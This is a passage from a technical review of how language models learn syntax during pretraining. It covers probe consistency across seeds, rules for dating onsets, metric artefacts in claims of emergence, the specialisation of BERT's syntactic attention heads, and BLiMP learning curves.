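Probe scores and the layers where probes recover the labels are much more consistent across seeds than the directions in which models encode those labels. In MultiBERTs, F1 differed little between seeds, but the probe subspaces that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared were more than 80° apart. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of a right angle, so the subspaces were little more alike than they would be by chance.

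A researcher should therefore train a new probe for each run. A probe from another run can fail even though the model encodes the label equally well, just as a frozen probe can fail on rotated vectors. An intervention that changes a model along a direction found by a probe can also fail if the probe comes from another run.

One possible workaround is to align the runs first. The researcher passes the same unlabelled sentences through both models, stores the vectors in matrices *X*<sub>A</sub> and *X*<sub>B</sub>, and finds the rotation *R* that minimises

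$$\| X_B R - X_A \|_F^2.$$

A probe trained on run A can then be applied to *X*<sub>B</sub>*R* for new sentences. This works only if the two runs' representations are close to rotations of each other. The SVCCA score between two LSTMs with different seeds peaked near 0.64, so a linear map could match their representations only partly.

The similarities between a model's layers are more stable across seeds than the coordinates of its representations. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every layer of a model with every other layer, and found very similar patterns across three seeds after 10 billion tokens of training. This helps explain how the best layer for a task can be the same in different runs even when a probe trained on one run doesn't work on another.

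### How averaging can hide a jump

The average over runs can look gradual even when every run changes abruptly. In an invented example, five runs each jump from a score of 20 to 50, at steps 18,000, 20,000, 22,000, 24,000 and 26,000 respectively.

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 18,000 | 1 | 26 | 13.4 | 20 |
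| 20,000 | 2 | 32 | 16.4 | 20 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 38 | 16.4 | 50 |
| 24,000 | 4 | 44 | 13.4 | 50 |
| 26,000 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The mean climbs steadily for 8,000 steps, but no run ever scores 26, 32, 38 or 44. The median jumps at step 22,000, but it hides the differences in timing between runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same problem for models of different sizes. When some runs succeed and others fail, the mean improves smoothly with size while the most common score jumps. The study therefore also plotted the share of successful runs and their average score separately.

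The standard deviation across runs helps distinguish gradual rises from sudden jumps at different steps. In the example, it is zero before and after the transition but over 16 points in the middle. If every run had climbed gradually at the same time, it would have stayed small throughout. The differences between MultiBERTs runs are minor, which suggests that the gradual rise in their average probe scores mostly reflects gradual rises in individual runs rather than jumps at widely different steps.

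Plotting every run separately avoids distortions from averaging. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this for image classifiers because averaging made individual runs look more variable than they were. Separate curves also help distinguish noise from repeatable changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found similar peaks and dips for the same example in different runs. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples. A dip in one probe trajectory might therefore recur with other seeds, but only further runs can show whether it does.

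### Reporting results from several runs

Researchers should plot each run as a thin line and draw the median over them. They should calculate an onset for each run before summarising, because the onset of an averaged curve may not match the onset of any single run. In the invented example, the median onset is step 22,000 and the range is 18,000 to 26,000. If a run never meets the onset criterion, researchers should still include it in the reported count, since leaving it out would make learning look more reliable than it was.

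For scores, the median and range at each checkpoint are easy to interpret with five or ten runs. Yao and colleagues, for example, report a median agreement accuracy of 96.9% at step 2,000 across ten seeds, with a range from 88.5% to 100%. The range should not be mistaken for a limit on what other seeds could do. If all runs come from the same procedure and ties are negligible, the chance that the next one falls outside the range of the first *n* is

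$$\frac{2}{n+1},$$

which is one in three after five runs and about 18% after ten.

Unstable runs belong in the main results, alongside a second summary that excludes them. The criterion for instability should not depend on probe scores, or researchers could remove the variation they set out to measure. Loss spikes are a suitable criterion because they are visible before anyone trains a probe.

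## Dating an onset and telling gradual from abrupt change

Comparing onsets between runs or papers requires a common rule, because two rules can give the same curve very different dates. A date alone also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Some rules are meant to detect a sudden acceleration, but they return a date even when the curve doesn't accelerate suddenly.

### One curve, several onsets

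Suppose a probe has the following accuracy over a run of one million steps:

| Step | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 84 | 90 | 92.5 | 94 | 95 |

An onset rule sets a required score and picks the first checkpoint that reaches it. For 90% of the maximum, the required score is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. For 90% of the improvement, it is

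$$60 + 0.9 \times (95 - 60) = 91.5.$$

| Rule | Required score (%) | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the improvement | 77.5 | 5,000 |
| 90% of the maximum | 85.5 | 10,000 |
| 90% of the improvement | 91.5 | 20,000 |
| 97% of the maximum | 92.15 | 20,000 |
| 97% of the improvement | 93.95 | 100,000 |

*Probing Across Time* confuses 97% of the maximum with 97% of the improvement in its text, which would change the date on this curve by a factor of five. Using the high thresholds is also closer to dating the plateau than the onset.

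The strictest rule is the most sensitive to noise because, near a plateau, a tiny error in the score can greatly shift the estimated onset. The score at step 100,000 exceeds the rule's threshold by only 0.05 points. If it were 93.9 instead of 94, the onset would move to step 1 million, the next checkpoint.

Rules of this kind also depend on when training stops. If the same run had ended at step 20,000, it would have reached 90% of its improvement at a score of only 89.25%, and the onset would have been step 10,000. A fixed threshold, such as 80% accuracy, avoids this dependence, but a small model may never reach a threshold that suits a large one. Whatever the rule, researchers should report the interval between the last checkpoint that fails it and the first that passes.

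### The break formula

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, date abrupt changes by the point of greatest acceleration. For a score *f* at step *t* and a chosen distance Δ,

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)].$$

The first bracket is the gain just after step *t*, and the second is the gain just before it. Here is the calculation for five invented values with Δ = 5,000:

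| Step | Score | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | |
| 5,000 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 2 | 26 | 24 |
| 15,000 | 40 | 26 | 4 | −22 |
| 20,000 | 44 | | | |

The break is at step 10,000, the last checkpoint before the jump. Using the first score above 30 as the onset would give step 15,000, the first checkpoint after the jump. Both dates describe the same event, so a gap of one checkpoint between papers that use different rules may come only from the rules. For a quantity that falls during training, such as loss, the formula needs the opposite sign.

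The formula always returns a step, even for a curve that never accelerates. In the probe curve above, each stretch is flatter than the one before, so if missing scores are filled in along straight lines, as Chen and colleagues do, the largest difference is 0 and occurs at arbitrary points on those lines. The formula cannot detect the steep rise before step 5,000 because it needs a score from before the rise began. A paper that reports a break should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the step where it occurred.

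The formula also amplifies noise. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent with standard deviation *σ*, the difference in the formula has a standard deviation of √6 *σ*, or about 2.4*σ*. For this reason, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, replaced the formula with the first checkpoint above a set threshold.

### Axes and smoothing

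The scale of the horizontal axis can make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 over one million steps. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, step 100,000 lies five sixths of the way across. The score is only 10 at that point, and it gains the other 90 points in the last sixth of the plot. A linear axis compresses early growth instead, so a change that looks abrupt on both axes is less likely to be an artefact of either.

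Smoothing makes jumps look smaller and later. An exponential moving average with a coefficient of 0.5 replaces each score with the mean of that score and the previous smoothed value. It turns the five values above into 10, 11, 12.5, 26.25 and 35.1. The largest gain between checkpoints drops from 26 points to under 14, and the first score above 30 moves from step 15,000 to step 20,000. *Probing Across Time* plots curves smoothed this way but calculates its dates from the raw scores, so dates estimated from the curves will tend to be too late.

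### Accuracy cut-offs

The choice of metric can also create a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection to claims that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, accuracy is roughly *p*<sup>L</sup>. For five tokens:

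| Probability that one token is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all five are right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The top row rises in equal steps, while the gains in the bottom row grow from 5 points to 26. In tests of GPT-3 models on arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues found sharp rises with model size when they required the whole answer to be correct, but smooth improvement when they counted how many tokens were wrong. With a larger test set, they also found that small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability.

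These results concern models of different sizes, but the argument also applies to checkpoints. In a minimal pair, a model assigns probability *p* to the grammatical sentence and *p̄* to the ungrammatical one. If the ratio *p*/(*p* + *p̄*) rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's accuracy on that pair jumps from 0 to 1. Average accuracy over many pairs rises gradually if their ratios are very different, because they cross 0.5 at different steps. Pairs from one narrow template might all cross together, which would make the average jump too.

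### When BERT's heads specialise

Chen and colleagues claimed to have found an abrupt change that is not an artefact of this kind. They studied syntactic attention structure (SAS), the tendency of particular attention heads to focus on a word's syntactic neighbours. They trained BERT-base with three seeds, largely in the same way as MultiBERTs, and analysed only the first 300,000 steps because training became numerically unstable for some seeds after that.

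Their measure reads syntax directly from the attention weights, without training a classifier. Let *α*<sub>ij</sub> be the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to word *j* when computing the new vector of word *i*. The head's guess for the word on which *i* depends is

$$f_{h,l}(i) = \arg\max_j \; \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji}).$$

If an attention head's strongest link to or from "keys" connects it with "are", the attention head is correct for that word. For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues chose the attention head that was correct most often, so subjects and determiners could have different attention heads. UAS is the share of words whose syntactic head these attention heads identify. The researcher must already know each word's relation to decide which attention head to consult, so this UAS is not the score of a working parser.

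The training loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs. UAS jumped at the start of that drop and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues call this jump the structure onset. BLiMP accuracy began to rise faster later in the drop, at what they call the capabilities onset. GLUE scores after fine-tuning rose abruptly along with UAS. Most BLiMP categories improved at the capabilities onset, although some had worsened at the structure onset. The representations' intrinsic dimension fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets.

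### Jumps under other measures

Chen and colleagues answered the objection about cut-offs by replacing both metrics with continuous ones. They averaged the attention weight on the correct word instead of counting correct guesses, and used the ratio *p*/(*p* + *p̄*) instead of BLiMP accuracy. Both curves still had a clear jump.

This rules out a hard cut-off as the whole explanation, but a continuous measure can still exaggerate a change. The probability ratio can be written as

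$$\frac{p}{p + \bar{p}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \log p - \log \bar{p}.$$

As *d* rises steadily from −3 to 3, the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.95, fastest in the middle. Averaging *d* itself would be a stricter test. Chen and colleagues also describe the ratio in terms of the probability of one special token, whereas their accuracy scores use the pseudo-log-likelihood of the whole sentence, so the continuous measure is not quite the same comparison without the cut-off. The attention result is easier to interpret because it averages the weights directly.

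They also checked whether the optimiser had simply begun to take larger steps. The learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the drop, and the rate then declined steadily. They plotted the scores against three measures instead of training steps: the size of the weights, their distance from the initial weights, and the approximate length of their path through training. The jumps still appeared in all three plots.

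Other researchers have also found abrupt changes with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, models trained on addition from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters when scored by their largest loss on any one token. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is a reason to check every apparent jump with a continuous metric, but it does not explain all of them.

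### Penalising syntactic attention during training

The order of the two onsets is what one would expect if grammatical predictions depended on specialised heads. It could also arise if a third change caused both. Chen and colleagues tested the dependence by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j), \qquad \gamma(i,j) = \max_{h,l} \alpha_{ij} + \max_{h,l} \alpha_{ji}.$$

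*L*<sub>MLM</sub> is the usual loss for predicting masked words, and *D*(*i*) contains the words that depend on word *i* according to an automatic parser. For each such pair, *γ* is the largest attention weight in any head, summed over both directions. The loss penalises attention between syntactic neighbours when *λ* is positive and rewards it when *λ* is negative. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for BLiMP.

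| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | GLUE (%), step 100,000 | BLiMP (%), step 100,000 | BLiMP (%), step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 74 ± 2 | 75 ± 5 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 2.17 | 59 | 74 ± 1 | 77 ± 1 |
| Syntactic attention penalised | 2.02 | 1.76 | 69 | 67 ± 3 | 62 ± 5 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 2 |

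The penalty prevented the jump in UAS, and BLiMP accuracy did not jump either. It was 7 points lower than in ordinary training at step 100,000 and 13 points lower at step 300,000. With three seeds per condition, each gap is slightly under two standard errors of the difference, so its size is uncertain.

Overall model quality doesn't explain why the penalised models did badly on grammar. The models trained with the reward had the highest loss of all and the lowest GLUE scores, yet they matched ordinary models on BLiMP.

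The evidence supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that SAS is necessary for grammatical capabilities to develop. Penalised models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. The penalty also applies to the strongest attention between two related words in any head, so it obstructs a direct route for information between those words as well as the specialisation of heads. A model with no specialised heads but free attention between related words might do better on BLiMP.

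Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with SAS. They add that whenever an intervention moved the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is stronger evidence of a dependence than the order in ordinary runs, because the interventions changed the timing.

### Releasing the penalty early

In another set of runs, Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention only at the start of training, then set *λ* to zero. A brief penalty made the structure onset earlier and the jump in UAS larger. Of the times they tried for lifting the penalty, step 3,000 gave the lowest loss at step 100,000 (1.75, against 1.77 for ordinary training). This comparison slightly favours lifting the penalty early, because they chose the time by its loss at that same step. By step 300,000 there was no significant difference.

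Applying the penalty for longer made the jump in UAS later and smaller, and applying it for long enough prevented the jump entirely. When the penalty was permanent, the loss had a break at about step 6,000, earlier than the main drop in ordinary training. The models were apparently learning another way to predict words. Removing the penalty during this transition led to worse loss and worse GLUE and BLiMP scores than removing it before or after.

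Chen and colleagues think the alternative relies on distant context rather than syntactic structure. They gave the penalised models text fragments of different lengths and found that prediction from long fragments improved first, then from progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, all lengths improved together. They point out that the change in ordinary BERT came later in training, when they were saving checkpoints less often, so several separate changes could look simultaneous.

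### No correlation across seeds

Chen and colleagues found no relationship between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models. If specialised heads support grammar, one might expect models with a higher UAS to do better on BLiMP. The *R*² values they report, −317 and −2,821, cannot come from an ordinary regression line scored on the data it was fitted to, which would give a value between 0 and 1. The evidence for the negative finding is therefore the scatter of the 25 models.

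The missing correlation is compatible with the results of the training interventions, because all 25 models had completed pretraining and may all have had as much syntactic attention as they needed. In the models with rewarded attention, BLiMP accuracy accelerated before UAS had levelled off, which suggests to Chen and colleagues that SAS only has to reach a certain level. Differences in UAS above that level might have no effect.

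Specialised heads could also matter while a model is learning and much less afterwards. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in the fully trained GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed". On a scale where 1 means the model continues the sentence as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 as if "bed" were, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads are left over from a stage of training when they mattered more. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints.

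### Gradual probe scores beside a sudden change in attention

In the MultiBERTs runs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed, probe scores for dependency labels had made most of their gains by step 10,000. This was at least 10,000 steps before the attention heads specialised in Chen and colleagues' runs.

| | Dependency labels in MultiBERTs | Loss drop in Chen and colleagues' BERT |
|---|---|---|
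| Steep phase (steps) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Length (steps) | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Last step divided by first | 10 | 1.5 |

The "gradual" rise and the "sudden" loss drop take about the same number of training steps. They look different on a logarithmic axis because the rise covers a tenfold increase in training and the drop only a 50% increase. The jump in UAS was shorter than the loss drop, so it is the more abrupt change on either axis. But part of the contrast between smooth probe curves and sudden breakthroughs comes from the axis researchers choose for their plots.

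Both results can be right because the two measures require different things. The dependency probe only labels each word's relation. It can achieve much of its accuracy from the identity of the word and its neighbours, and it learns from thousands of annotated sentences how to combine weak clues from every layer. The attention measure counts only the strongest link in a single head. Information spread thinly over many heads can therefore raise the probe's score while leaving UAS low.

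The architecture also suggests this order. A head computes its attention weights from the vectors of the layer below, so it can pick out a verb's subject only if those vectors already distinguish likely subjects from other words. Some decodable information about grammatical roles would therefore have to appear before the specialised heads. Neither study tested this inference.

Averaging over relations that the model learns at different times could also smooth the probe curve, and a separate curve for each relation might rise more sharply.

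The claim that labels were decodable before the heads specialised holds only when the dates for the two events come from different runs. Chen and colleagues also measured UAS in the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints, and it had already levelled off by step 20,000, the first trained checkpoint. The heads in those runs therefore specialised earlier than in Chen and colleagues' own runs, possibly during the same 9,000 steps in which the probes improved.

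The two sets of runs also differed in the text they processed. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' first 10,000 steps covered 133 million tokens. With 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens per step, Chen and colleagues' models could have processed

$$20{,}000 \times 256 \times 512 \approx 2.6 \text{ billion}$$

tokens by the beginning of the loss drop, almost 20 times as many. (Their own figure of about 13 million tokens for 100,000 steps appears to be a slip for 13 billion.) Their learning-rate schedule was planned for one million steps instead of two million, and the two studies tested syntax on different annotated corpora.

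Comparing probe scores and attention UAS directly would take fairly little work, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues released their early checkpoints. A researcher could measure both on the same checkpoints, using the same sentences and onset rule. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational and recommend training interventions like those of Chen and colleagues for studying a particular task.

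### The same change in left-to-right models

Aoyama and Wilcox measured UAS in Pythia and in small GPT-2 models they trained themselves. In these models too, UAS rose suddenly before BLiMP scores improved. They were mainly interested in human reading times, which language models predict best around the time of this change and, in most cases, less and less well afterward.

For Pythia they place the change at about 2 billion tokens, close to step 1,000, where van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores in the smaller Pythia models were only beginning to rise. So the heads in Pythia seem to specialise at the start of the steep phase in probe scores, while the comparison between the two BERT papers puts specialisation after it. The Pythia dates also come from separate papers, and the preceding checkpoint is at step 512, so the change could have happened anywhere between the two checkpoints.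 Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the BERT order as general.

Dates are also hard to transfer between models trained with different batch sizes. When Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size in training GPT-2 models, the timing of the change depended on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar effect for induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. Converting steps to tokens therefore doesn't fully correct for a difference in batch size.

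An overall UAS can also hide which heads are changing. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied BLiMP categories on which a model improves only after a delay, and measured attention from the decisive word to the earlier word that determines its form. Around each delayed improvement, this attention rose in a few heads, and the heads that changed most differed between categories. In other layers, it stayed stable or fell.

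### Specialisation and the size of the dataset

In most pretraining, a model at a later step has also processed more text, so an onset could reflect either the time spent optimising or the amount of data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training small BERT models, with 4 layers of 8 heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The masked words stayed the same on every pass, so repetition added no new examples. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and they measured UAS at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

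Across these separate models, UAS rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Models trained on little data overfitted early, and their heads never specialised. With enough data, UAS also jumped during training. The pattern held at four learning rates. However, Catteau and colleagues stopped each run at its best checkpoint, so the exact dataset size required may depend on the learning rate.

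These dataset sizes are tiny compared with the amount of text in Chen and colleagues' runs, which had processed

$$20{,}000 \times 256 = 5.12 \text{ million}$$

sequences before their loss drop began. If tens of thousands of sequences are enough, a shortage of different examples is unlikely to have delayed specialisation in those runs, and optimisation is the more probable cause. The comparison is rough, since Catteau and colleagues used a smaller model, shorter sequences and a warm-up of 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Their overall UAS also differs from Chen and colleagues' measure, because it takes the one head that does best on all relations together instead of a separate head for each.

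Catteau and colleagues then analysed a simplified attention layer in which they could calculate the change exactly. Its task is to find the one informative token in a sequence of random vectors. In one version, the informative token contains a hidden direction that is always the same and another whose sign flips at random between sequences. Two identical heads can use the constant direction, but to use the flipping one they have to specialise, one for each sign. The control variable is

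$$\alpha = \frac{N}{D},$$

where *N* is the number of training sequences and *D* is the number of dimensions in each vector. As both grow towards infinity, the heads remain identical up to a critical value of *α* and begin to separate beyond it.

This is a phase transition in the strict sense used in physics. The heads separate continuously from zero, with an abrupt kink in the curve where the separation begins. Researchers who call a steep rise in a probe trajectory a phase transition usually mean something looser, and no finite set of checkpoints could establish the strict kind. Catteau and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own BERT results.

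The simplified model also shows how steady growth can look sudden during training. In a version of it without a constant direction, let *m* measure how closely the heads match the strongest hidden direction. At the start *m* is close to zero, and it grows as

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\, e^{C\tau},$$

where *τ* is training time and *C* is a constant that depends on the shape of the loss. The time needed to reach a small threshold *ε* is therefore

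$$\tau = \frac{1}{C} \log \frac{\varepsilon}{|m(0)|}.$$

If *m* grows at a constant relative rate from 0.0001 to a threshold of 0.1, it is still only 0.01 after two thirds of the time needed to reach the threshold. A plot would look flat and then turn sharply upwards. An onset rule would give the time when the growth became visible, long after it had begun.

The same constant determines how much data the heads need. With a penalty of strength *λ* on large weights, the part of the training objective that depends on a small *m* is approximately

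$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\, m^2.$$

While *λ* is greater than *αC*, the objective is lowest at *m* = 0 and the heads learn nothing about the hidden direction. They specialise once *α* exceeds *λ*/*C*. A larger *C* therefore means both an earlier change during training and a smaller critical dataset. Catteau and colleagues derived this exact link for a strong penalty and very small initial weights, so it does not predict the step at which a real BERT will change.

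When the hidden directions differ in strength, the simplified model learns them one at a time as the data grows, from strongest to weakest. BERT did not clearly do this, since UAS for its four most frequent relations, including subjects and determiners, rose at about the same dataset size. Catteau and colleagues suggest that rarer or more complex relations might need more data, but testing this would require a separate curve for each of them.

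The analysis also showed that, with a weak penalty on the weights and too little data, the two attention heads could differ merely because they had fitted different chance patterns in the training set, without either learning the flipping direction. Dating specialisation by the step at which heads first differ would therefore place it too early, so the measure has to compare each head with the syntactic relation itself.

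## Comparing probe curves with tests of grammatical judgement

A probe curve and a BLiMP curve from the same run start and end at different scores, so researchers have to rescale them before asking which rises first. The answer can depend on the choice of scale, probe and test.

### One scale for both curves

Suppose that a probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% during training, while BLiMP accuracy rises from 50% to 85%. At one checkpoint they stand at 88% and 64%. As shares of their maxima, these scores are

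$$\frac{88}{95} \approx 93\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{64}{85} \approx 75\%.$$

As shares of their improvement, they are

$$\frac{88-60}{95-60} = 80\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{64-50}{85-50} = 40\%.$$

On the first scale, which gives each score as a share of the maximum, the model seems to have learned three quarters of what BLiMP tests, but it has made less than half of its eventual gain. This scale counts the starting score as learning, so these two curves would start at 63% and 59% before any training. *Probing Across Time* used it to place RoBERTa's probes ahead of its BLiMP average, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower on the second scale, which gives the share of the eventual gain.

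Zhang and colleagues rescaled their probe results so that the worst model on each task scored 0 and the best scored 1. For BLiMP, they set 0 at the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Syntactic probe results reached 90% of their total improvement with about 10 million words of pretraining text. Nearly all the improvement on agreement tests came between 1 and 10 million words, so the two improved over similar amounts of text. Models needed up to 100 million words to reach 90% of their improvement on questions with a displaced "who" or "what". The results compare separate finished models, so they concern amounts of text and not training steps.

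Rescaling scores by their total improvement is unreliable when they barely change. For one BLiMP set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error near 50% is about 1.6 points if the pairs are independent. If accuracy rises only from 50% to 53%, that error is more than half of the total improvement. Rescaling would also make a set that rises from 0% to 50% look fully learned, although the model has only stopped preferring the wrong sentence. Researchers should also plot the raw scores and mark the chance level.

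### Do models learn grammar in the same order?

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked accuracy on all 67 BLiMP sets during training. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues trained four copies of a 4-layer GPT-2 with different seeds, one 12-layer GPT-2, and two sizes of TransformerXL, a Transformer designed for longer contexts. The main training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion words in total. They then correlated the 67 accuracies from each checkpoint with those from other models' checkpoints.

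| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four seeds of the small GPT-2, at the same step | correlation near 0 at step 0, very high from step 10,000 |
| 4-layer and 12-layer GPT-2, at the same perplexity | correlation above 0.9 |
| The same two sizes, pair by pair | kappa of 0.83 |
| GPT-2 during training and finished models by other developers | correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 |

Choshen and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to align models that learn at different speeds. They could not do this for TransformerXL because it has a different vocabulary, so they compared its curves with GPT-2's by eye. The evidence across architectures is therefore weaker than the evidence across seeds and sizes.

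Choshen and colleagues also trained the small GPT-2 on web pages, film subtitles and news. Changing the text had more effect than changing the seed, but the effect shrank as training went on. The small model was most similar to a given checkpoint of the larger one when their average accuracies were about equal. From this, they concluded that models learn grammatical phenomena in roughly the same order, so average accuracy predicts which phenomena a model has learned. A model based on five-word sequences did not show the same similarity, even when average accuracies matched.

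As with the probe trajectories of different Pythia sizes, part of the high correlation may arise because some sets are easier than others throughout training. A more direct test would find when learning begins on each set in each run and correlate the rankings between runs. The small GPT-2 also reached an average of only 67%, so its trajectory covers only the early part of what larger models learn.

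### Irregular curves and lasting errors

Individual BLiMP curves often don't rise smoothly to a plateau. *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) classified the curves of ten models from two architecture families, by eye and with fitted polynomials. According to *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026), the shapes included steep early rises that flatten, S-shapes, U-shapes and several less regular forms. Islands, binding (which noun a word like "herself" can refer to) and negative polarity items (words like "ever" that need a context such as negation) remained difficult across models.

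Choshen and colleagues found test sets on which accuracy fell almost to zero. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports curves for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens. The model's accuracy on one set, which tests reflexives in sentences like "It's herself that Karen admired", rose early and then gradually fell well below chance.

The pattern also appears in Chinese. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) evaluated 705 checkpoints of Pythia-style models, covering five sizes, three seeds and 47 points in training. For most phenomena, accuracy hardly improved over the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply. For several others, it fell before recovering. The published curves average all 15 models at each point, so they don't show whether accuracy dipped in every model.

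Manna and colleagues studied errors that appear early and persist. They trained a 12-layer version of OPT, Meta's left-to-right language model, on a 100-million-word corpus meant to be closer to a child's experience of language. For each BLiMP set, they compared the total perplexity of the grammatical sentences with that of the ungrammatical ones, early and late in training.

| Lower total perplexity early | Lower total perplexity late | BLiMP sets |
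|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | 34 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | 9 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences | 24 |
| Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences | 0 |

By the last five checkpoints, the model had come to prefer the grammatical sentences in one of the 24 sets, which tests subject-verb agreement with irregular plurals. In the other 23, about a third of BLiMP, its preference for the ungrammatical sentences persisted.

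Manna and colleagues propose that these errors occur because the model first learns which words tend to follow one another, and gets stuck when those statistics favour the ungrammatical sentence. One set contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "about" is 649 times as frequent as "irritating" after "is". A model that used only neighbouring words would therefore rate the ungrammatical sentence as more likely.

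They judged that 14 of the 24 sets were fair tests of this explanation and that 12 of those fitted it. But they made these judgements by hand, after sorting the sets by outcome, and had not yet built the word-pair model that would test the explanation properly.

Comparing total perplexities can also misrepresent accuracy. Suppose that in nine pairs the grammatical sentence has a perplexity of 50 and the ungrammatical one 60, while in a tenth pair the values are 400 and 100. The model is right on nine of the ten pairs, but the total is 850 for the grammatical sentences and 640 for the ungrammatical ones, so the method would record a wrong preference.

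Calling the errors "lasting" also requires some caution. Manna and colleagues used a single seed, and their last checkpoint, at step 30,800, came before the end of the 32,000-step warm-up specified in their settings, so the learning rate was still rising. Further training might have corrected some errors, although the GPT-2 trained on 10 billion tokens also scored well below chance on two of the 24 sets, including the one with "It's herself".

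### What an overall average hides

A model that knows nothing but word frequencies shows how misleading a BLiMP average can be. Choshen and colleagues found that such a model scored 100% on seven sets, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. Its average over those 16 sets is

$$\frac{7 \times 100 + 98.1 + 8 \times 0}{16} \approx 49.9\%,$$

which looks like guessing even though the model has a consistent preference in almost every pair. An average can also rise while part of the model's performance gets worse. If eight categories improve from 90% to 92% and two fall from 45% to 40%, the average goes up from 81.0% to 81.6%.

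Graichen and colleagues reviewed 25 papers with English BLiMP results, 14 of which reported only average scores. In the other 11, the median score for fully trained models was above 85% in every agreement category and below 75% for islands, binding and negative polarity items. An average BLiMP curve may therefore lag behind a probe curve only because of the harder categories.

### Why the two curves can disagree

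A simple calculation helps explain the possible mismatches. Suppose the model's preference within a minimal pair is the sum of two contributions:

$$\log P(\text{grammatical}) - \log P(\text{ungrammatical}) = g + c.$$

*g* is the effect of the grammatical information that the probe targets, and *c* is the effect of everything else, such as word frequency and neighbouring words. Real models may not combine the two so simply. In each row of this invented example, a probe can decode the grammatical information perfectly.

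| Situation | *g* | *c* | Sum | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information has no effect | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| Information has an effect but other cues outweigh it | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | wrong |
| Other cues are enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | correct |
| Earlier checkpoint of one run | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | correct |
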